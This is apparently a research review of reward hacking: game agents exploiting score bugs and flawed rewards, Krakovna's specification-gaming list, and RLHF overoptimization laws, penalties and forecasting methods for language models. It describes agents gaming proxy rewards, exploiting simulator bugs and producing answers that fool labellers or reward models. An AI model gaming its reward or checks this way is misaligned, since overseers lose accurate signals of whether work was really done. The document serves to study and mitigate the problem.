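Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy that behaves acceptably, and assume that the proxy and true rewards are correlated in the situations that policy encounters. They count a result as reward hacking only if the trained agent earns less true reward than the base policy.

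For the highway merge, their base policy imitates a standard model of human driving. In this traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the correlation is positive. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation across their own agents' episodes, because the correlation depends on whose behaviour is measured. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp permanently, so data from ordinary driving gives almost no information about what happens when a car does.

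Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward. Let G be the trained agent's gain in true reward over the base policy, and g its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the correlation is r, then

G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the agent's states and actions differ from those of the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If the agent needs a divergence of 4 to get the same proxy gain, the lower bound drops to −0.375, so the true reward may fall.

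This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty that grows with the divergence. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty based on KL divergence, but it compares only the actions that the two policies would choose, and small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looks similar to it, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on differences in action cannot in general guarantee an improvement. This may partly explain why Pan and colleagues' detectors, which compared actions, missed some failures.

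Chi-squared divergence penalizes rare situations much more heavily than KL divergence does. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the chi-squared divergence by training a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's.

They tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' environments, with five training runs per setting. The table shows the median true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. The two penalty rows use the best penalty strength for each environment.

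| Training method | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1,330 | −12.20 | −73,400 |
| Proxy, best chi-squared penalty on situations | −1,150 | −10.68 | −47,600 |
| True reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

Without a penalty, the agents did far worse than the base policy in all three environments. With the chi-squared penalty on situations, they achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only 16% in the epidemic simulation. The proxy in that simulation leaves out political cost, and keeping the agent close to past policies can't supply that information.

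The results also depend on the penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. In the traffic simulation, a quarter of the best strength gave a median of −54,350, almost as bad as no penalty. In their theory, the recommended strength depends on the correlation, but a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to estimate that correlation first.

These experiments confirm that the three environments can produce severe reward hacking, but they don't retest the effect of network size, because Laidlaw and colleagues used one size per environment. They also tuned the training so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied.

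## How much optimization each reward tolerated

Few of the known failures come from controlled experiments that varied the optimizer. For the rest, the only evidence of how much optimization a reward tolerated is whatever figures the project published. The table lists an amount of optimization at which each reward still worked, an amount at which it had failed, and the repair. A cell is empty where no source gives that information.

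| Reward | Optimizer | Still worked at | Had failed at | Kind of failure | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurisko's credit for heuristics | Eurisko's own heuristics | | Among the first heuristics it produced | Bad maximum | Code that heuristics cannot change |
| Low stress in aircraft braking | Evolutionary algorithm | | Almost immediately | Simulator bug | |
| CoastRunners score | Reinforcement learner of 2016 | | | Bad maximum | Three proposals, none tested |
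| Scores of five Atari games | Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN | | Early in 200 million frames | Sub-optimal loop | Better exploration (proposed) |
| Q\*bert score | Simple evolutionary algorithm | Up to 2 hours on 400 processors | 10 hours on 400 processors, in one of three runs | Game bug | |
| Asterix score | Rainbow | Scores below 1,000,000 | A score of 1,000,000 | Counter error | Ignore the reset |
| Staying out of sight in hide-and-seek | Two teams learning together | 110 million games | 380 million games | Simulator bug | Hiders learned to lock the boxes |
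| Frozen reward models in three Atari games | Deep Q-learning | | 200 million frames | Bad maximum | New comparisons during training |
| Average speed with a merging car | Reinforcement learning, networks of many sizes | One hidden layer of 4 units | | Bad maximum | Penalty for unusual traffic situations |
| OpenAI Five's shaping rewards | Self-play | 770 petaflop/s-days | No failure recorded | None | None needed |
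| Winning at Go | KataGo's self-play | 15,000 GPU-days | No failure recorded | None | None needed |

Nine of the 66 cells are empty, seven for amounts of optimization and two for repairs. OpenAI published no training figures for CoastRunners. For the frozen reward models (Ibarz and colleagues) and the merging car (Pan and colleagues), charts show roughly where the true reward fell, but the papers give no number. Pan and colleagues chose the four-unit network as their trusted policy for the merging task, so larger networks may have worked too.

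Of the nine failed rewards, only those for Q\*bert, Asterix and hide-and-seek have figures in both columns. All three failed because of an error in a game or simulator. None of the four rewards with a bad maximum has both figures, although a stronger optimizer should worsen that kind of failure most reliably.

### Early failures, late failures and none

Eurisko's credit system and the aircraft fitness function failed after almost no search. The Atari loops also appeared early. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the Elevator Action agent stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over. Such loops are weak play, so their early appearance is little evidence of how much optimization the score could tolerate.

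The later failures mostly needed skill. An Asterix agent has to earn a million points before the counter resets. The Q\*bert bug appeared only after the agent completed the first level, and the seekers learned box surfing only after the hiders began locking the ramps. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that an agent can find only if it reaches the treasure room, the last room before the next level. A version of Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that let it stay in that room and collect points without limit.

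How much optimization a reward tolerates therefore depends partly on how far into the game its flaw lies. If an agent could have triggered the Q\*bert bug from its first jump, the same scoring rule would probably have failed much sooner.

The merging car and the frozen reward models also belong with the later failures, though this is less certain. The car merged properly with small networks but parked with larger ones. The frozen models had failed by 200 million frames, but they may have failed well before that. In Hero, the agent learned to take shots that narrowly missed a spider because the reward model scored them like hits. CoastRunners can't be placed in either group without a figure for how much its agent was trained.

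Sorting the same cases by type of reward gives this picture:

| Type of reward | Failed early | Failed later | No recorded failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by researchers | Eurisko's credit, aircraft braking | Merging car | OpenAI Five |
| Score built into a game | Five Atari loops | Q\*bert, Asterix | |
| Learned from comparisons | | Three frozen models | Six frozen models |
| Result of a contest | | Hide-and-seek | Go |

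A reward's type is a poor predictor of its group. Hand-written rewards appear in all three groups. Of the nine frozen reward models, three fell in one group and six in another, even though Ibarz and colleagues built them all the same way and trained against each for the same number of steps.

Rewards seem to have tolerated more optimization when agents trained against learning opponents, as OpenAI Five and KataGo did by playing copies of themselves. Hide-and-seek only partly fits this pattern. Hiders learned to stop seekers from box surfing, but seekers could not stop hiders from running out of the play area. Competition therefore seems to protect a reward only against exploits that the opponent can counter within the game.

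Two rewards are too few to show which feature kept them from failing. A reward can hold up without matching the objective exactly, as OpenAI Five's shaping rewards did. Weak optimization can't explain the lack of recorded failures either, because both programs trained with far more computation than the Atari agents.

Whether a reward has "no recorded failure" also depends on which records one accepts. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a 2019 reimplementation of AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when passing was allowed. The entry cites a set of slides and omits the reward and the amount of training. Two passes in a row normally end a game of Go, so I suspect a fault in the program or very weak play, but the entry has too little detail to confirm either.

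### Why the tolerances do not share a scale

The table gives optimization in frames, games, processor-hours, GPU-days, points and hidden units. Converting even the closest pair, frames and games, requires knowing how long a game lasts. A billion frames of Q\*bert is 400,000 games if each takes 2,500 frames (about 40 seconds), but 40,000 if each takes 25,000. Games usually get longer as an agent improves, so the conversion changes during a single run.

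A reward's tolerance for larger networks can't be converted into a tolerance for longer training. The River Raid proxy, for example, withstood larger networks but not longer training.

KL divergence can be calculated for almost any policy, but for game agents it mostly reflects the number of decisions. An agent that always takes its top-ranked action out of 18 ends a 30-minute Atari game about 78,000 nats from random play, whatever its score. Choosing the best of 60,000 outputs gives a divergence of 10 nats, but this doesn't mean that the Atari agent optimized its reward 7,800 times as hard.

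Computation is the closest thing to a common unit of optimization. OpenAI Five used about 7 × 10²² operations. If each processor in the Q\*bert experiment performed ten billion operations a second, which is only a guess, a 10-hour run on 400 processors used about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. On that estimate, OpenAI Five's reward tolerated 500,000 times the computation at which Q\*bert's failed. But the comparison ignores how much of the computation went into running the game, how large the networks were and how well each algorithm learned from its data.

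Ratios avoid the need for units. Box surfing appeared after about 3.5 times as many games as the hiders had needed to start locking the ramps. The Q\*bert bug appeared between an early check and a final one that came at least five times as late. But these ratios depend on when the researchers checked. A check after nine hours might have shown Q\*bert's score still intact or already broken, and either result would have narrowed the range.

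### Counting the policies an optimizer tried

A rough count of the policies tried is a possible substitute measure of optimization, because every optimizer has to try some. The evolutionary algorithm that Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran on Q\*bert tried at most a few million networks per run.

Rainbow's count is the number of times its network was updated. Toromanoff and colleagues updated it once every four decisions, and 200 million frames contain 50 million decisions, so a run produced about 12.5 million policies. Each policy controlled the game for only 16 frames, or about a quarter of a second, whereas each evolved Q\*bert network played a whole game. Rainbow's higher count does not mean that it searched more widely, because consecutive policies were almost the same.

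A count is most informative about blind search. Suppose that one random policy in a million triggers some exploit. The chance that 800,000 independent random policies include at least one that does is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^800,000 ≈ 55%.

An exploit that a blind search finds within a hundred tries is probably common among random policies. If the search finds none in 800,000 tries, any exploit is probably rare among them, though a guided search might still find one easily.

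Rewards for intermediate steps can guide an agent to an exploit just as they guide it to the intended behaviour. The number of tries an agent needs to find an exploit therefore depends on these rewards as well as on how rare the exploit is. They can shorten the search, as clicks do for someone opening a combination lock. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, and someone who learns only whether it has opened may have to try most of them. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 100 tries are enough.

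A count also doesn't measure how thoroughly the optimizer tested each policy. A Q\*bert network that found the bug as inconsistently as the best one had a 73% chance of missing it in its single training game, and would then have looked ordinary.

For these reasons, counts are useful mainly for comparing runs of one algorithm on one reward.

### Krakovna's list

Most of what people know about reward hacking in games comes from anecdotes. The best-known collection is *Specification Gaming Examples*, which Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind started in April 2018. It began with 30 cases from earlier lists, and anyone can propose others through an online form. Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020. A copy saved in April 2024 has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* mentions "over 70 empirical examples".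 Krakovna considers these, together with examples from human systems, strong evidence for specification gaming.

To qualify for the list, a behaviour must satisfy the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna checks each submission, and the list is meant for clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. The list includes the Elevator Action loop, which Toromanoff and colleagues describe as sub-optimal play, but not the four similar loops they reported.

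Many entries cite research papers, but others rest on YouTube videos, a tweet, a bug report on GitHub, a comment on Hacker News or an article on the gaming site Kotaku. Fourteen of the 62 entries come from Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes, whose organisers were looking for striking stories. Between a quarter and a third of all entries involve errors in a simulator or a game's code, depending on how one classifies the doubtful ones.

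The number of entries differs from the number of independent failures. Hide-and-seek is one entry with four exploits, while a single experiment with frozen reward models by Ibarz and colleagues accounts for three entries. The list also has no columns for how long an agent trained, how many runs behaved normally or how strong the optimizer was. The 2024 copy omits the merging car, which comes from one of the few studies that varied the optimizer's strength.

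The list's sixty-two cases, from very different systems, are ample evidence that reward hacking happens and that designers will not foresee every loophole. But they cannot show how often reward hacking happens, because the list has no entries for rewards that worked.

Suppose researchers run 1,000 projects and the reward fails in 100 of them. They publish half of those failures because they make good stories, but only 2% of the 900 successes lead anyone to write that the reward caused no trouble. Readers find 50 accounts of failure and 18 of success, so failures make up 74% of the accounts but only 10% of the projects.

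Less dramatic failures probably go unreported too. A boat on fire is easy to notice and fun to share, but an insulin policy that costs slightly too much looks normal unless somebody calculates the cost.

### Three studies with denominators

A few studies report both how many games or rewards they tested and how many went wrong. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate, calculated as if the cases were a random sample.

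| Study | Tested | Failures | Share | Plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 61 Atari games | 5 loops | 8% | 3% to 18% |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 9 frozen reward models | 3 collapses | 33% | 7% to 70% |
| Pan and colleagues | 9 constructed proxies | 5 falls in true reward | 56% | 21% to 86% |

The ranges are wide, and none of the three samples was random.

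Toromanoff and colleagues mention the loops in passing and do not say that they checked every game for them. They also report that agents learn to do nothing in Pitfall and Tennis, where random play loses far more points than it wins. In Tennis, this can mean not serving. Adding those two games brings the count to 7 of 61. All seven look like weak play, so the number of reward failures among them could be zero. However, the seven do not include Bowling, where the clipped reward did favour bad play.

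The Atari scores were also tested with fairly weak agents. Rainbow-IQN's median result was 3.1% of the way from random play to the human world record, so in half of the games the agent never came close to the level at which a flaw like the Asterix counter would matter. A low failure rate among agents this weak is little evidence of what stronger ones would do.

The frozen reward models failed in three of the nine games, and the choice of games may explain that whole rate. The three were Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which Ibarz and colleagues added because they are hard to explore. The models failed in none of the six games that had appeared in earlier work. One possible reason is that points are rare in hard-to-explore games, which leaves a reward model with few examples of what earns them.

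Pan and colleagues' rate of 5 in 9 applies only to deliberate errors. Their collection of policies for testing detectors doesn't give a reliable failure rate, although 38 of its 74 policies are labeled problematic. One of the researchers assigned the labels by comparing each policy's true reward with that of the others, and the collection leaves out ambiguous policies.

Every such failure rate also depends on how much the rewards were optimized. Q\*bert's score would have counted as a success at the early check and as a failure in one of three runs at the end.

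It is also hard to decide what counts as one reward. Popov and colleagues corrected the reward behind the flipped brick before publishing it. Their work would count as a success in a survey of published rewards, but as at least one failure and then a success if the survey included every draft. Most designers probably revise their rewards in the same way, and few count the drafts.

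## Reward models for language, 2020 to 2026

In language model research, unlike in most of the game cases, people optimized a single learned reward by measured amounts until quality fell. They used the method from the Atari experiments with human comparisons, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when applied to language models.

### Summaries that people stopped preferring

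Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries, which accounts for about 5 percentage points of their preference rate.

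During training, the policy's reward was the reward model's score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers trained several policies against one early version of the reward model, varying the penalty's weight so that the policies ended at different distances from the starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers liked them less while the reward model still predicted improvement, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. One of these policies ended 250 nats from the starting model. The researchers' two final models ended at 14 and 18 nats.

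The penalty controls this distance only loosely. Halving its weight from 0.10 to 0.05 took a policy from 3.8 nats to 19.

The same study tested how far a learned reward and a written one could be optimized before summary quality fell. The written reward was ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by counting the words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest score from either ROUGE or a reward model. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model.

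The reward models sometimes favored changes that didn't improve a summary. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice, the smaller reward model gave a summary a higher score 66% of the time when "What should I do?" was added at the end, compared with about 26% for a model five times larger. But the larger model scored a post's title written twice above the title written once 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

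Reward models also agreed with people less often on the optimized summaries. The larger reward model matched labellers' choices 70% of the time on summaries from a model trained by imitation and 62% on those from the final RLHF model. Labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the drop probably reflects harder choices more than a failing reward model. At 14 nats, the reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with one another.

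### A large model in place of the labellers

Every point on such a curve takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human labellers. This gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human judgements for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

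The comparison is only meaningful if the gold model is much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and that using proxies much smaller than the gold model simulates this limitation.

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe how the gold reward changes. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n,

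R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β ln d).

In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then tested it at up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold reward well. The formula for reinforcement learning is known to be wrong at the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

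### Where the peaks lie

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd² has slope α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd ln d has slope α − β − β ln d, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
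| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| d where the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, where it has risen by 2 × (1 − 0.25 × 2) = 1. By the usual formula for best-of-n, 4 nats correspond to just under 148 draws. The gain is gone at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws. Someone who draws a few thousand answers therefore loses part of the gain but has little chance of ending up worse than the starting policy.

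The position of the peak is far more sensitive to β in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. With α = 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 7.4 nats to about 403 in reinforcement learning, but only from 1 nat to 4 in best-of-n. A small error in estimating β can therefore lead to stopping training far too early or far too late.

### What moved the peak

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α was the same at every size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from errors building up more slowly.

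More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but using 8,000 different ones gave a substantially better result. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data.

Policy size barely changed the point at which the gold reward peaked. The larger of the two policies gained less from training because it started with better answers, and the proxy overstated the gold reward by almost the same amount for both. This similarity is surprising given the traffic experiments, where larger networks did worse. A sudden change at some larger policy size remains possible.

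In these experiments, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not change the gold reward at any given distance. Ending training early would have had the same effect on the gold reward. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend on their training settings.

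### Noise, extrapolation and heavy tails

Random noise in a reward model cannot by itself explain a falling gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, each normally distributed. An answer with a high proxy score then owes it partly to quality and partly to luck. If the gold reward has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, each extra point of proxy score brings 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 points of gold reward on average. The proxy score overstates the gain, but the average gold reward keeps rising as optimization increases.

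Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They have seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Heavy-tailed errors in a reward model can do great harm even when they are independent of quality. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². One output in a million then has an error above 1,000. Moving 1% of a policy's probability onto such outputs adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence and raises the average reward by more than 10. One output in a trillion has an error above a million. Moving 0.01% of the probability onto those outputs adds less than 0.002 nats and raises the average reward by more than 100. A KL penalty fails here because the second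 move raises the reward more with less KL divergence.

With normally distributed errors, the same two moves add only about 0.05 and 0.0007 standard deviations. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the optimal policy as useful as one likes. The paper also measures the errors of existing reward models and finds them consistent with light tails, but it warns that future rewards may have heavy-tailed errors because heavy tails are common in real-world quantities. The proof does not contradict the falling gold curves, because the errors there probably depended on the kind of answer, such as its length, and were not just independent noise.

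### The same curve without a separate reward model

Since 2023, many developers have skipped the reward model and trained the policy directly on people's comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It relies on the fact that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight w has a known best policy, in which an answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(reward/w). Solving for the reward gives

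reward = w·ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for each prompt.

Every policy therefore implies a reward for each answer. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to predict people's choices, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each at seven penalty weights, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. All three methods produced the familiar rise and fall in quality. Runs with a weak penalty often peaked after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest.

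Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model's performance began to decline almost at once, and it moved furthest from its starting point. The largest model was more robust, and its performance declined little or not at all under IPO. This is probably because a larger policy is also a larger reward model in direct training, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models withstand more optimization.

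The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data do not show which is right. Among models of the same size, neither training loss nor a policy's accuracy at predicting people's choices tracked the quality of its summaries, so these usual training statistics gave little warning of the decline. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

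### Repeated rounds of labelling

Fresh comparisons had prevented lasting exploits in Atari, where frozen reward models failed. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what they would do for language models. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, and α and β stay the same. Each stage covers d/k and earns (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so the total is

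R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Relabelling with k stages adds βd ln k compared with a single stage. The second stage adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so each adds less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment over four rounds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies 70 or 160 million, and the policy 410 million. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and a new proxy was trained on those choices. The proxies matched the gold model more closely each round, although for most methods the gains faded after three rounds. Beyond about 200 nats, policies from the first round fell to negative gold scores, while those from the fourth stayed positive. Some overoptimization remained under every variant.

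The details of the procedure made a large difference. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no clear advantage over using the latest one.

Restarting the policy from its original state in each round was the safest choice. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered, with average gold rewards no higher than zero in the third and fourth. The shrinking gains match the formula of Gao and colleagues, but the results count against their prediction. Their calculation assumes that each stage continues from the previous one, while the method that produced the best results discards the policy changes from earlier rounds.

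### A limit set by the number of comparisons

The 2022 formulas leave a practical question open, which is how far a policy should move when its reward model learned from a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published an answer in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

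√(min(ln M, K)).

This formula comes from two separate limits, both of which assume that gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The first is that raising the average reward by m takes m²/(2σ²) nats, so K nats can raise it by at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. Even perfect use of the data can do no better than picking the best of those 2M answers, whose reward is on average at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean.

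With 600 comparisons, the second limit is about 3.8 standard deviations. With 300,000 it is about 5.2, so 500 times the data raises the limit by only 37%. Doubling the limit from 3.8 would take about a trillion comparisons. These figures are on the high side because they treat every answer in the data as a possible reply to every prompt. Most are not, and the theory accounts for this.

Under the old law, which applies to one fixed reward model, gold reward rises, peaks and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. The new law gives the highest gold reward that the best use of the data could reach, which levels off where the old curve falls. Further optimization does no harm in the theory because the ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the data. A trained network is not such a proxy, so a real policy can still get worse beyond the useful distance.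 In both laws, the early gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

Under the new law, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data justifies about 6.2 more nats (ln 500). A larger increase risks overoptimization, while a smaller one wastes some of the data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, the proposed law, a curve in √(ln M), explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M, 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. A statistical test did not distinguish between the √(ln M) and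 ln M curves for this proxy, but it favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies with error-free labels.

The law held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, and when they reweighted a fixed pool of answers instead of picking one. It also held even though the gold scores were somewhat skewed rather than normally distributed. The researchers did not test it on human preferences or by training a policy. The largest best-of-n run corresponds to only 8 nats, so the tests provide little evidence about the longer distances that reinforcement learning covers.

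### Forecasts made before training

Two studies from late 2026 try to predict the effect of optimization before a policy is trained. The first, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to predict the effect of changing a reward model. Developers often edit a reward model that overvalues headings, lists or length, then wait for an expensive training run to learn whether the edit worked. The method takes several answers to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with the old and the new reward model. It then calculates the covariance between the change in score and any feature of the answers, such as the number of headings. A positive covariance predicts that training will produce more of the feature.

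In a made-up example, a policy writes four answers to a prompt. Two have 200 words and no headings, and two have 400 words and two headings each. The edited reward model subtracts one point from each answer with headings. The covariance of the change in score with the number of headings is −0.5, and with length it is −50. The forecast is therefore that the policy will use fewer headings and write shorter answers, although the edit did not take length into account.

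The researchers tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy in 54 training runs of 200 steps each. The forecasts agreed across the six starting policies on 20 changes, and got the direction of all 20 right. They also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length. A method that adds up the value the reward model assigns to each formatting feature explained 50%, and predicted length poorly. These results exclude two of the eight edits, which made answers grow until 48% and 30% of them, respectively, hit the length limit.

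They also forecast how each edit would change the gap between the proxy reward and a gold reward from two stronger models. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted ranking of the edits almost matched the real one, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The edits that had looked best in a short trial tended to be the worst later, and almost all of the late change was in the gold reward. Replacing the whole reward model with one of three better ones caused no such reversal.

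The second study predicts human judgements directly. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with texts that several people have rated and a proxy score for each. They estimate the gain in human ratings from shifting probability towards high-scoring texts as

gain = A√K + BK,

where K is the KL divergence. A measures how closely the proxy and human ratings move together. B corrects for what happens among the texts that the proxy scores highest, and a negative B means that the gain is tailing off. With d for √K, this is Ad + Bd², the same shape as the best-of-n law, but the constants come from ratings collected in advance rather than from a curve fitted afterwards.

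The forecasts were accurate on texts not used to make the estimate. In a collection of rated summaries, the real gain at 0.10 nats averaged 0.215 rating points. The forecast missed by 0.017 on average, and by 0.031 without the B term. But 0.10 nats is very little optimization, since just choosing the better of two answers takes 0.19. Choi and colleagues say that a negative B does not predict a collapse. When they trained a policy with DPO, using a second reward model in place of people, it achieved about half the gain of the idealized shift at the same KL. A developer can use their method to judge whether a proxy is worth optimizing gently, but not to find where its peak lies.

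### What a gold model cannot stand in for

A gold model measures how well a proxy copies the labels, but labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Labellers may choose answers that only seem right, as the judges of the robot hand did. Stiennon and colleagues describe earlier work in which labellers thought the summaries were good but the researchers thought they were poor. A gold model trained on such labels would have shown steady progress. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers carefully to prevent this, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

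Gold and proxy models are also similar kinds of networks trained on related data, so they may make the same mistakes. If both score a bad answer highly, it counts as a success, and the experiment underestimates overoptimization. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n with 10 draws selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With between 100 and 1,000 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was about a tornado, and its gold score was −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the selected answer described a pothole that lets water through and damages vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

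The policies in these experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues expect their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

The same rise and fall appears on problems with known answers, which can be scored without labellers or a gold model, so gold models do not cause it. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 draws, or about 5.2 nats. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

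Yu and colleagues reduced the fall by penalizing unusual solutions. They trained a small network on typical solutions to predict the reward model's internal features, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that the reward model's score was unreliable. Subtracting this error from the score kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% with 512 draws. Choosing by the smallest error alone did nearly as well, at 80.3%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the error alone gave 22.1% and the combination gave 11.0%, so including the reward model's score made the choice worse there.

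## Which lessons from games carry over to learned reward models

People commonly draw five lessons from reward failures in games: proxies that work early fail under stronger optimization, failure comes suddenly, more capable agents exploit more, failures are easy to see and patch, and exact rewards hold up. When testing these lessons on language models, it matters which kind of reward a study used, because much of the recent evidence concerns hand-written rewards, especially test suites for computer programs. A test suite is closer to a game score than to a learned reward model, because it has specific flaws that a programmer can find and fix.

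### What changes between a game agent and a language model

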